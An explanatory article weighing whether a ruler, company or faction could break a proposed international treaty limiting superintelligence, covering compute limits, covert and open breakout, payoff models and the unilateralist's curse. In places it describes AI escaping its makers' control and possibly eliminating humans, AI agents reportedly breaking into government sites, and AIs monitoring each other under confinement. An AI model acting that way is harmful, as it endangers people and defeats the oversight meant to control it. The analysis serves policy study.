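# Could one dictator or rogue actor override a global agreement to build only safe AI?

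## What would the agreement forbid, and how could it be overridden?

A safe-AI agreement is an international agreement that would permit AI development judged safe and forbid or limit the rest. None is in force as of November 2026, but research groups have drafted several, mainly because they worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An obvious objection is that a dictator could ignore the agreement. So could an elected president acting alone, or a company or military faction inside a state that had signed. Any actor that develops AI the agreement forbids is a violator, whatever its political system.

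Nobody has tried such an agreement yet, so its provisions are only proposals, and claims about how well it would hold are arguments and estimates.

### Weights, FLOP and chips

A current AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called model weights, with hundreds of billions or more in a large model. Software sets these numbers during training, rather than engineers writing them by hand. It passes data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model or train it further without paying for the original training.

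Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Nvidia H100, the AI chip that policy writers use as a yardstick, can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would need about 96 years to train DeepSeek-V3. A thousand would need about five weeks, and longer in practice, because chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data from each other.

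So a developer at the frontier needs thousands of chips working together, plus the electricity to run them, and a treaty can set limits based on the number of chips. Their supply also depends on very few companies. MIRI's *Summary* of the same draft points out that Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC's key machines come only from the Dutch firm ASML. Since chips differ in speed, the draft counts them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same computing power.

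### Two proposals

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In November 2025 they published a full treaty text, with fifteen articles and commentary. The other detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, released in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which the US and China strike a deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. It is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, outlines it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

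| | MIRI draft (November 2025) | Plan A (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring. No further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. | Companies keep training, under a ceiling on capability that the US and China raise together. |
| Chips | Every cluster above 16 H100e moves into a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. | New chips and nearly all existing ones go to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other country audits. |
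| Research | Bans or controls on work that advances general AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification. | Cheap measures to slow progress in methods, but no attempt to stop it entirely. |
| In charge | An Executive Council, at first only the US and China. | The US and China, with other countries as near-voteless observers. |
| Duration | Until the dangers are under control, potentially decades. | A slowdown through the 2030s. |

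The MIRI limit is deliberately low. It is below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it. People could keep using those models. Because many of their weights are on the open internet and no government can recall them, Scher and colleagues added a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training of a finished model. Anyone may train anything below 10²² FLOP. Between that threshold and the MIRI limit, developers must hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute, use only whitelisted techniques, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

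An owner who stays under the chip limit can break the training limit only slowly. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to reach 10²² FLOP and would need about two years at full speed to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. The draft's definition also covers chips in separate places if fast links join them or if they share one workload, because a violator could otherwise split a large cluster into many small legal ones.

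That arithmetic holds only if training methods stay the same, but they have been improving. This algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP would match today's run of 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the week-long job on sixteen unmonitored chips would produce what the treaty now bans. A single invention can also bring a large saving at once. In the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold saving.

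The draft therefore restricts research, which is its most contentious part. MIRI's list covers training spread across many sites, more efficient AI chips, new ways to fabricate them, and methods that would greatly raise general capability or greatly cut the compute it takes. Some of this work would need review, and parties would be barred from conducting, funding or sharing some of it. Medical diagnosis, industrial automation and other narrow uses would stay legal. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea. They think a cap on compute would gradually become useless without a research ban, and they have a point if the threefold figure is roughly right.

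The US and China hold power over all this as the two members of the Council, which acts by consensus. A technical body runs the monitoring and can propose new limits, and its director can change the thresholds alone for thirty days in an emergency. Either Council member can veto the technical body. The Council also approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site, so on its face the text would let the US or China block an inspection of its own facilities. However, the agreement also has both countries run independent checks with their own intelligence services.

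Plan A involves the same two countries and the same chips, but it allows AI development to continue. In Alexander's account, companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek still train and sell models inside the whitesites, and the moving ceiling prevents either country from pulling ahead. In the mid-2030s, both governments stop raising the ceiling, with AI at about the level of top human geniuses. They then put vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. If the work succeeds, superintelligence comes afterwards.

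The drafts disagree about whether that middle step is safe. Plan A relies on physical confinement and supervision. Data centres would have so little outgoing bandwidth that copying the weights out would take decades, and AIs from rival companies would watch each other, with human monitors as a further check. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI to solve alignment an irresponsible gamble, because early human-level systems may be unable to do the work or may not be controllable while they do it. Alexander worries instead that a halt with no end date would give the deal time to collapse, let projects using hidden chips catch up, and let methods improve until a university cluster is enough to build the forbidden AI.

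Neither proposal removes the risk that a ruler will break the agreement, but they differ in what AI that ruler could use. Under the MIRI limits, a ruler who seized every data centre in the country would find old models. Under Plan A, by the late 2030s, the same ruler would find millions of AIs as good as the best human researchers and could order them to build the next generation. The other countries would also have such AIs to defend themselves.

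### Why the drafts don't just say "safe"

A treaty that permitted safe AI and banned the rest would be unenforceable, since nobody can yet certify that an AI system is safe. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose to limit compute because no one can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training it. After training, researchers can sometimes find patterns in the weights that go with particular inputs or outputs, but they can't say with certainty why a model made a given choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation.

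Events in 2026 support them on this. OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision, broke into an Australian government portal and several US government sites, and similar reports from other laboratories followed, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. This happened even though these companies have strong commercial reasons to know how their products behave.

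Superintelligence is no easier to define. The MIRI text defines it as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which inspectors cannot test for. Anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is therefore presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had already built a draft treaty around a global compute cap in 2023, before either proposal appeared.

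A compute limit is a crude proxy for danger. It restricts large models that would never hurt anyone, which is why the MIRI draft allows exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology. It also misses dangerous systems that need little compute, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would not survive the success of a different way of building AI that needs fewer chips. Plan A's ceiling limits capability, which is the right thing to limit, but someone has to measure capability reliably enough for two rival governments to accept the result. If the measurement is taken after training, the system may already be too capable.

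### Four ways to override it

In a covert project, a state stays in the agreement and develops forbidden AI in secret. It sends delegates to the meetings and lets inspectors into its declared data centres (those whose chips it has reported to the other parties), while the forbidden work goes on elsewhere or is disguised as permitted work inside them. Secrecy gives the state more time, because other states don't respond to what they haven't noticed, but it also limits the project's size. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave a secret project only the small remainder. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably don't exist today, but that this may change as governments realise what superintelligence would mean for their power.

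In an open breakout, a state stops complying without hiding it and uses its chips for forbidden work. Verification, the procedures by which parties check on each other, can only give warning of this. The MIRI draft allows a state to withdraw lawfully with twelve months' notice, during which it must help ensure that it keeps no capacity to build superintelligence. A leader in a hurry would be unlikely to take this route. Scher and colleagues considered the drastic remedy of decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a breakout might take a decade or more. They decided against it to keep the benefits of existing AI, accepting a shorter warning time. Most of a breakout's danger comes from that choice, because the violator would already have working data centres full of chips.

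A state that never joined the agreement would not violate it by building forbidden AI, so members would have to deny it the means. Under the MIRI draft, only members may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence, and they would control exports of those chips and of the machines that make them. How much of a threat non-members pose depends on how far behind they are. Scher and colleagues guess that if the US alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the US and China paused without global enforcement, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These rough estimates from 2025 are for catching up with the frontier at that time, not for reaching superintelligence.

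The remaining possibility is that a faction or company acts against its own government. A laboratory might hide a training run from the regulator, officers might take over a data centre, or employees might steal the weights of a monitored model and train it further. Unlike a president running a covert project, such a group would have its own country's police against it. The MIRI draft requires each government to ban the forbidden training runs by anyone in its jurisdiction, halt any it discovers and report them. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for a government to keep track of.

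Other countries may be unable to tell a rogue company from a covert state project. A government caught with a secret laboratory has a strong incentive to blame a contractor.

### Why one success could be enough

Arms treaties usually survive some cheating. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force although India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea left it and built them too. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement on superintelligence could not tolerate such cheating, because a single superintelligence, built anywhere, would be comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. There are two separate arguments for this, and they make opposite assumptions about how well the violator's project goes.

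In the first case, the project's makers lose control of the AI system, meaning that it pursues aims they did not intend and they cannot stop it. If the system is much more capable than any human institution, the harm spreads beyond the violator's borders. Scher and colleagues think this would plausibly end in human extinction, either because the AI removes people who might build a competitor to it or because it uses the world in a way that leaves no room for humans. Nobody has observed anything of this kind, and specialists disagree about how likely it is. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

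In the second argument, the project succeeds. The AI does what its owner wants and gives the owner an economic, military and technological lead that nobody can contest. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the current path, perhaps one to ten individuals would control the first such system. In a violator state, it might be one. Other countries and the violator's own citizens would then live on whatever terms that person chose. This argument also depends on the lead being large and coming too fast for anyone to match. If rivals were only months behind and able to catch up, the violator would have a strong weapon but would not dominate them.

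A ruler may expect to stay in control of an AI and lose control of it anyway. Such a ruler is hard to deter by warning of the danger, because they don't expect it to happen to them.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are far from adopting either draft. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next exchange was due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation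 and competition* (2026).

The meeting on 19 November produced friendly statements and a few loose commitments. Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump, in a speech at the same summit, rejected any "globalist" regulation of the technology. A day later, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The US had tightened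 its limits on China's access to advanced chips that same week.

None of this restricts training runs. MIRI's suggested path to a treaty has three stages. Countries first make joint promises not to misuse AI and each track their own chips, then set up secure channels between officials, and then negotiate limits that each side can verify. The incident channel belongs to the second stage. Leaders of other states have signed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which is a non-binding political statement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

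## Why would a ruler break it?

A covert project is a bet for a ruler. If it works, the ruler may dominate every other state. If other governments catch it in time, the ruler faces sanctions or an attack. If the AI escapes control, the ruler may die along with everyone else. Rough numbers help show what a ruler would have to believe for the bet to look worth taking.

### The bet in numbers

Say that complying is worth 0, domination +10, detection −5 and catastrophe −100. These values are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Let x be the ruler's own estimate of the chance that the project ends in catastrophe if nobody catches it. With a 60% chance of detection, the sum is:

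Value of breaking the agreement = 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × (10 × (1 − x) − 100 × x) = 1 − 44x

This is positive only if x is below 1/44, or about 2.3%, so a ruler who puts the danger at 1% builds and one who puts it at 5% doesn't. With an 80% chance of detection, the value falls to −2 − 22x, which is negative even when x is zero. A ruler who was certain that superintelligence is safe would therefore still comply.

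| Chance of detection | Value of breaking the agreement | The ruler breaks it if x is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 − 110x | 9.1% |
| 40% | 4 − 66x | 6.1% |
| 60% | 1 − 44x | 2.3% |
| 80% | −2 − 22x | never |

With these payoffs, the ruler's opinion of AI risk stops mattering once the chance of detection exceeds two-thirds. Below that, the decision depends heavily on this opinion, which may be wrong. A ruler who believes the risk is 1% will act on that belief even if the true risk is 50%. The ruler also acts on the perceived chance of detection, so even good inspectors won't deter a ruler who expects to fool them.

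### What the numbers leave out

The zero for compliance fits a ruler who is content with things as they are. A ruler who expects a coup, a lost war or a prison sentence after the next election is already facing a loss. If they rate that future at −4, they have less to lose by breaking the agreement, and a project with the same 80% chance of detection becomes worth trying whenever x is below about 9%.

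The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, noted that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes later lost their regimes and their lives, which gives other authoritarian leaders a personal interest in keeping their own programmes. An AI agreement could offer rewards for complying, but a ruler would have to believe that the rewards will still be there in ten years.

The −100 is also doubtful, since it only fits a ruler who minds humanity dying far more than they want to dominate it. An old or ill ruler who thinks only of their own life might rate catastrophe at −20. With a 60% chance of detection, they would build at any x below 8.3%, instead of 2.3%.

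Other omissions make cheating look better than it is. The calculation assumes that every undetected project produces superintelligence. If half of them failed, a ruler facing a 60% chance of detection would never find cheating worthwhile, even with x at zero. A small secret project with few chips may well have a less than even chance of success.

### Would understanding the danger be enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think breaking the agreement would appeal only to a ruler who misjudged the risk. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a government that understood superintelligence would have no incentive to rush ahead, because its own leaders would die too. Those leaders would want to join the treaty and help enforce it. Leaders take risks and start wars, but they don't usually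 set out to destroy themselves. North Korea, for example, broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some state might be reckless enough to try if its ruler believed that AI had a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. In the example above, a ruler with that belief would build if the chance of detection were below about 47%. They think the real odds are far worse, and that building superintelligence with anything like present knowledge would be suicide.

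Many well-informed people disagree with them. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more, so most gave it less. A ruler who shared the 38%'s view would comply in the example even without inspectors, because 10% is above the highest threshold in the table. A ruler who understood the arguments about AI could still side with the majority, and then might not comply.

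The two most important rulers don't seem close to the MIRI view either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, says that Chinese leaders do not see AI as an existential threat. Their companies are short of compute, he says, so they think AI is a long way from improving itself beyond human control. They worry more that AI could help start a mass movement against the Communist Party. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that drew on a Reuters report, says that in September 2026 Donald Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" raising scenarios that won't happen. These are public positions, and Trump or Xi Jinping may think something else in private. Xi has also called for keeping AI under human control.

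Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even an unconvinced ruler would hesitate to build superintelligence if the leaders of the US, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the UK believed their survival depended on nobody building it, and said plainly that they would treat any attempt as a threat to their lives. In the example, the coalition makes the penalty for being caught so large that the sceptic's x no longer matters. If the payoff for being caught is −20 instead of −5, the switch comes at a detection chance of one-third. This seems the stronger of their two arguments, because it requires convincing most of the powerful leaders rather than all of them. It works less well if the unconvinced ruler governs one of those six countries.

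### One mistaken ruler is enough

Suppose ten actors are able to build forbidden AI, and building it would be a mistake. Each has a 5% chance of misjudging this and going ahead. If they err independently, the chance that none of them builds it is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. If N actors each independently have a probability p of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of the paper's examples, twenty nations could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides that the benefits exceed the costs, so the planet cools. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong,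 2016) explains that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

All the actors in the model want what is best for everyone, and their errors are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. But only the most hopeful estimate affects what happens. In a more detailed version, each actor's estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value of acting is −1. With just four actors, the chance that someone acts is about half. A ruler who hopes to dominate the world also has a selfish motive, so the real problem would be worse than in the model.

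The risk rises steeply with the number of actors. If each has a 5% chance of building, the chance that at least one does is 10% with two actors, 23% with five and 64% with twenty. This is a good argument for limiting how many actors hold the chips. But if an agreement is meant to last for decades, successors count too, because each new ruler makes the judgement again. Ten states with three rulers each would make thirty judgements, and the chance of at least one error would be 79%.

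These figures depend on rulers making errors independently, which is unlikely because they read the same research and see the same accidents. If either all of them made the mistake or none did, the chance of a mistake would stay at 5% however many rulers there were. Real rulers are somewhere between full independence and this extreme. A visible disaster with a weaker AI system might frighten all of them at once, but a dictator who hears only from loyal advisers judges more independently and probably less well.

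An actor who knows about the curse can also correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that before acting alone, you should ask what would have to be true for you to be the most optimistic of the group. Usually the most likely explanation is that you've made a mistake. In one version of their model, where errors in estimating the action's value have a standard deviation of 1, two actors should each wait until their estimate is above 0.54, and four actors should wait until it is above 1. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse is not a general flaw of collective action, and that people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. That's true, but it doesn't help much with rulers, because someone prepared to defy every other government is unlikely to be modest about their own judgement.

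Another reply, the post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, starts from Bostrom and his co-authors' admission that unilateral action has often turned out well. The usual examples are scientific dissenters and whistleblowers, including Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and his co-authors answer that we may remember the successes better. A simpler answer for superintelligence is that a world that survives a bad leak may not survive a bad AI. Still, a ruler who thinks all the others are cowards may well see themselves as another Ellsberg.

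The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If a treaty needs every member's signature, the government that likes it least can block it alone, just as any one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. A safe-AI agreement might never take effect if every capable state had to join first.

### Cheating out of fear

A state with no ambition to dominate may still cheat out of fear, because it suspects that the others are already cheating.

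Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb possible. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first vowed to keep this to himself because he thought it a threat to mankind. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which started the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat, but by then the work no longer depended on him.

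Inspections strong enough to stop an ambitious ruler may fail to stop one who fears that a rival is secretly building superintelligence. Suppose the ruler rates defeat by that rival at −100, as bad as extinction, and could prevent it by building superintelligence first. With an 80% chance of detection, a ruler without this fear complies however safe they think AI is. A ruler who sees a 10% chance that a rival is secretly building superintelligence and will succeed is on the edge of breaking the agreement if they think AI is perfectly safe. If they put that chance at 20%, they break the agreement whenever x is below about 9%.

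This kind of fear was easy to find in September 2026. David Sacks, a leading Trump adviser on AI, said on television that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could check whether it kept its promises. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). China accused the US of trying to hold Chinese companies back to build a monopoly. Each side could cite an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which said that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China but also that the US should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining about fearmongering, according to The New Indian Express' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*.

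A government that sees every call for restraint as a trick will see demands for inspection as a trick too. That makes defection out of fear hard to prevent. But a frightened state, unlike an ambitious one, loses its reason to build if it learns that its rival isn't building.

### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2024) build an argument on that remedy in *The Manhattan Trap*, which responds to Americans who want a crash programme to reach superintelligence before China. They accept their opponents' premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are well-informed and care most about survival. They argue that a race is self-defeating if those premises hold.

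A state that raced would face three dangers, the first of which is war. If superintelligence could cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have a strong reason to attack the data centres before the project finished. The racing state could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand what was happening, if it could hide a project of that size, or if its rivals thought they were winning. None of these helps the case for racing, because rivals who don't understand the stakes aren't racing, and rivals who think they are winning are so close that the state would have no time left for safety work.

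A ruler who broke the agreement could also lose control of the AI. Gradual improvement would give other countries time to catch up, so a decisive advantage would require a very fast jump in capability. Control is hardest during such a jump, because methods that worked on last month's system may not work on this one. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that it is more likely, and would be worse, if the racers are right that AI can provide a decisive advantage.

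A state that wins the war and keeps control of its AI still faces a risk from the people who run that AI. One company, project leader or part of the security services could be stronger than the rest of the country combined. That would make a coup much easier, so even an American project to defend democracy might end it.

If leaders see all this, Katzke and Futerman argue, they are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma you do better by cheating whatever the other side does. In a trust dilemma you'd rather cooperate as long as the other side does too, and you cheat only if you expect them to. Their illustration gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. A state that builds alone gets 2, and the state that held back gets 0. (Their printed table has those last two in an unusual order, but the text makes the meaning clear.)

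With these payoffs, a state should hold back as long as it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other is holding back too. This is why they say verification can work even when it is far from perfect. But if the 2 were a 12, building alone would beat peace, and a state would do better to build however much it trusted the other. The argument therefore depends on the lone builder doing worse than a state at peace, which depends partly on x. A ruler who puts the danger at 1% and expects to escape detection is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if a neighboring country is in a trust dilemma.

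Katzke and Futerman admit that a rational state can still choose to build. They imagine an American government that is close to building superintelligence and gives itself a 90% chance of controlling it. The government sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it stops, and it considers Chinese domination no better than extinction. It builds because that carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20% if it stops. They propose lowering the 20% chance through inspections and mutual assurance, which takes fewer resources than winning a race.

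The argument also has a gap when applied to rulers rather than states. A coup by the people who control the AI is a danger to the country, but a ruler who expects to be the one in control would count that power as a benefit of building it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are much more doubtful that states would hold back. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They consider a moratorium that begins when tests find dangerous abilities such as hacking or autonomous operation. They argue that armed forces want exactly those abilities, so generals would take a test result meant to stop a project as evidence that the project was worth having. Each side would also carry on for fear that the other was working in secret.

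They say this even though they think a state that let AI systems run AI research at full speed would probably lose control of them. They expect some officials to accept a chance of disaster above 10% if the alternative is losing to a rival, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." For comparison, they note that the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The 2.3% threshold in the example above is more than seven thousand times as high.

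The objection from Hendrycks and his co-authors is strongest against the kind of pause they describe, a voluntary one that nobody checks. Both the MIRI draft and Plan A include inspections, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage could restrain states where a bare promise would not. The objection's strength also depends on which abilities the agreement forbids. Katzke and Futerman would leave military drones and cyber tools to separate treaties and ban only the largest general-purpose projects, which look different from ordinary civilian AI. That would give the generals some of what they want, but it would not satisfy a general who wants the most capable system there is. Those projects would also be harder to single out if better training methods made them smaller.

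### Are dictators the special danger?

People who ask about a dictator overriding an agreement usually assume that dictators are more likely to do it than other leaders. Nobody can test this for AI, but the record of who tried to build nuclear weapons is a reasonable comparison.

For a long time, political scientists found that democracies and autocracies seemed about equally likely to seek the bomb. In *Making It Personal* (2014), Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks argued that earlier researchers were wrong to group all dictatorships together. Soviet leaders after Stalin had to keep the support of the party leadership, and Khrushchev lost his job when he failed to. In a personalist regime, a single leader dominates the state, and neither the party nor the army can stop that leader.

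Way and Weeks (2012) set out the method and figures in an earlier draft, and some numbers may have changed before publication. They measured personalism with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces and whether the ruling committee merely approves the leader's decisions. Stalin and Mao count as personalist on this measure, but Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin don't. They then checked which countries were pursuing nuclear weapons in each year from 1946 to 2009, using two lists because historians disagree about when some programmes started.

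Personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7% of their years on one list, against 2.1% for all other regimes, and in 5.4% against 2.7% on the other list. After Way and Weeks adjusted for the number of neighbouring states, military resources and wealth, personalist regimes had about five to six times the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons that other regimes had. They left alliances and past conflicts out of their main models because a personalist ruler may cause those too, but the effect remained when they added measures of conflict and rivalry.

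Part of the gap could come from incompetence. Libya spent 33 years on a failed programme, and each of those years counts towards the personalist total. When Way and Weeks looked only at who starts a programme, personalist regimes were still about two and a half times as likely to start one in a given year in their basic model. This comparison is more relevant to a treaty, where the worry is the decision to begin. But the evidence for it is weaker, because it rests on only 15 to 17 programme starts and in some versions is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

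One explanation for why personalist dictators seek nuclear weapons would also apply fairly well to AI. A dictator who fears a coup can't safely build a strong army, because the generals might use it against him. Nuclear weapons protect him from foreign enemies while leaving the power with scientists, who are less likely to overthrow him. An AI project in a guarded data centre would appeal to him for the same reason, and AI could perhaps monitor the generals too. Personalist rulers also have nobody at home to stop them from funding such a project, as when North Korea kept funding its bomb while its people starved.

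Unlike a nuclear programme, an uncontrolled superintelligence might kill the ruler who owns it. Dictators who want weapons to survive therefore have a reason to avoid building one, provided someone dares to tell them about the danger.

Later research found that leaders' backgrounds matter as well as the type of regime. Former rebels are more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons once in office, apparently because they prize independence and put little faith in allies. Taku Yukawa studied leaders from 1945 to 2000 and found that those educated in Western countries were generally less likely to seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An inspector would therefore also want to know who is in charge. Many of today's dictatorships are becoming more personalist, according to Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), which also notes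 that some dictators who sought the bomb failed spectacularly. A ruler who wants forbidden AI may likewise be unable to build it.

### Elected leaders and secret agencies

Although the rate is higher among personalist dictators, most of the danger may not come from them. Of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons today, five (the US, Britain, France, India and Israel) built them under elected governments. Voters often approve of the bomb. Way and Weeks point out that it has been popular in France, India and Pakistan. They also cite earlier work by Matthew Kroenig, who found democracies more likely to seek it, perhaps because they respond to public pressure.

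The AI race already has some of that pressure. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI with human-level general ability. Trump has repeatedly said that whichever nation leads in AI "wins". If an elected president signed a safe-AI agreement, opponents would also accuse them of giving the race away. Congresswoman Kat Cammack, quoted in The Week, has already said that Beijing would be happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing down.

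An elected leader may also have reason to break the agreement. A president who could lose the next election and fears prosecution afterwards has the same incentive to cheat as a dictator who fears a coup. Elections do limit leaders, courts, journalists and rival parties can expose a secret programme, and some scholars think democracies keep non-proliferation promises better once they have made them. But if a controlled superintelligence would make its owner stronger than the courts, that president would have little fear of the usual penalties for breaking the law.

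A government may not know what its own agencies are doing. Way and Weeks describe research on "strategic enclaves", groups of security officials and scientists who gain enough independence to push a weapons programme in isolation from the rest of the state. Open government makes this harder, but the United States was a democracy when the Manhattan Project grew to about 0.4% of its GDP, and Harry Truman learned the project's full purpose only after he became president. An intelligence agency that feared a Chinese project might start a small one of its own, call it defensive research, and not tell the president until later.

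## Who has the means, and how long would they need?

Anyone who wanted to break a safe-AI agreement would need chips. The US and Chinese governments could both find plenty within their own borders, though China has fewer. Most other rulers would have to buy chips, smuggle them, or obtain a model that someone else has already trained.

### The arithmetic of a training run

A simple formula gives the time that a training run takes:

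time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

An H100 chip has a top speed of 990 trillion 16-bit operations (FLOP) a second. For a large run, it is reasonable to assume that chips achieve 40% of their top speed in practice, a share called utilisation. At that rate, 500,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second, or about 6 × 10²⁷ in a year.

For comparison, xAI trained Grok 3 with about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was the largest training run known in mid-2025, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), though companies have probably trained larger models since. Half a million H100s could repeat the Grok 3 run in a little over three weeks, and would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half.

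The formula leaves out the experiments researchers need to run before the main run. These also take compute, and some have to happen one after another, however many chips there are. Berg and Ho think this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took so long and needed so much human effort. Nobody knows how many FLOP superintelligence would take, so any number of years the formula gives is based on a guess.

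### Governments with chips of their own

The US has by far the most chips to work with. American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e that chipmakers have sold since 2022, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, worked out what the US could do if the government pooled private companies' chips and spent on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. At the same share of today's GDP, the peak years of those projects would cost about $122 billion and $244 billion. American companies were already on course to spend about that much on AI chips, so the government would mainly have to pool them. By the end of 2027 it could have the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and do a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 500 times the size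 of Grok 3's. On the existing trend, a run that large would come about two years later. Pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much compute.

The cluster would draw about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Nobody could hide that, so the cluster would only be possible in an open breakout. Berg and Ho assume full political support and don't predict that such a project will happen. They also point out that a war over Taiwan, one of the more likely reasons to start such a project, could cut off the supply of chips.

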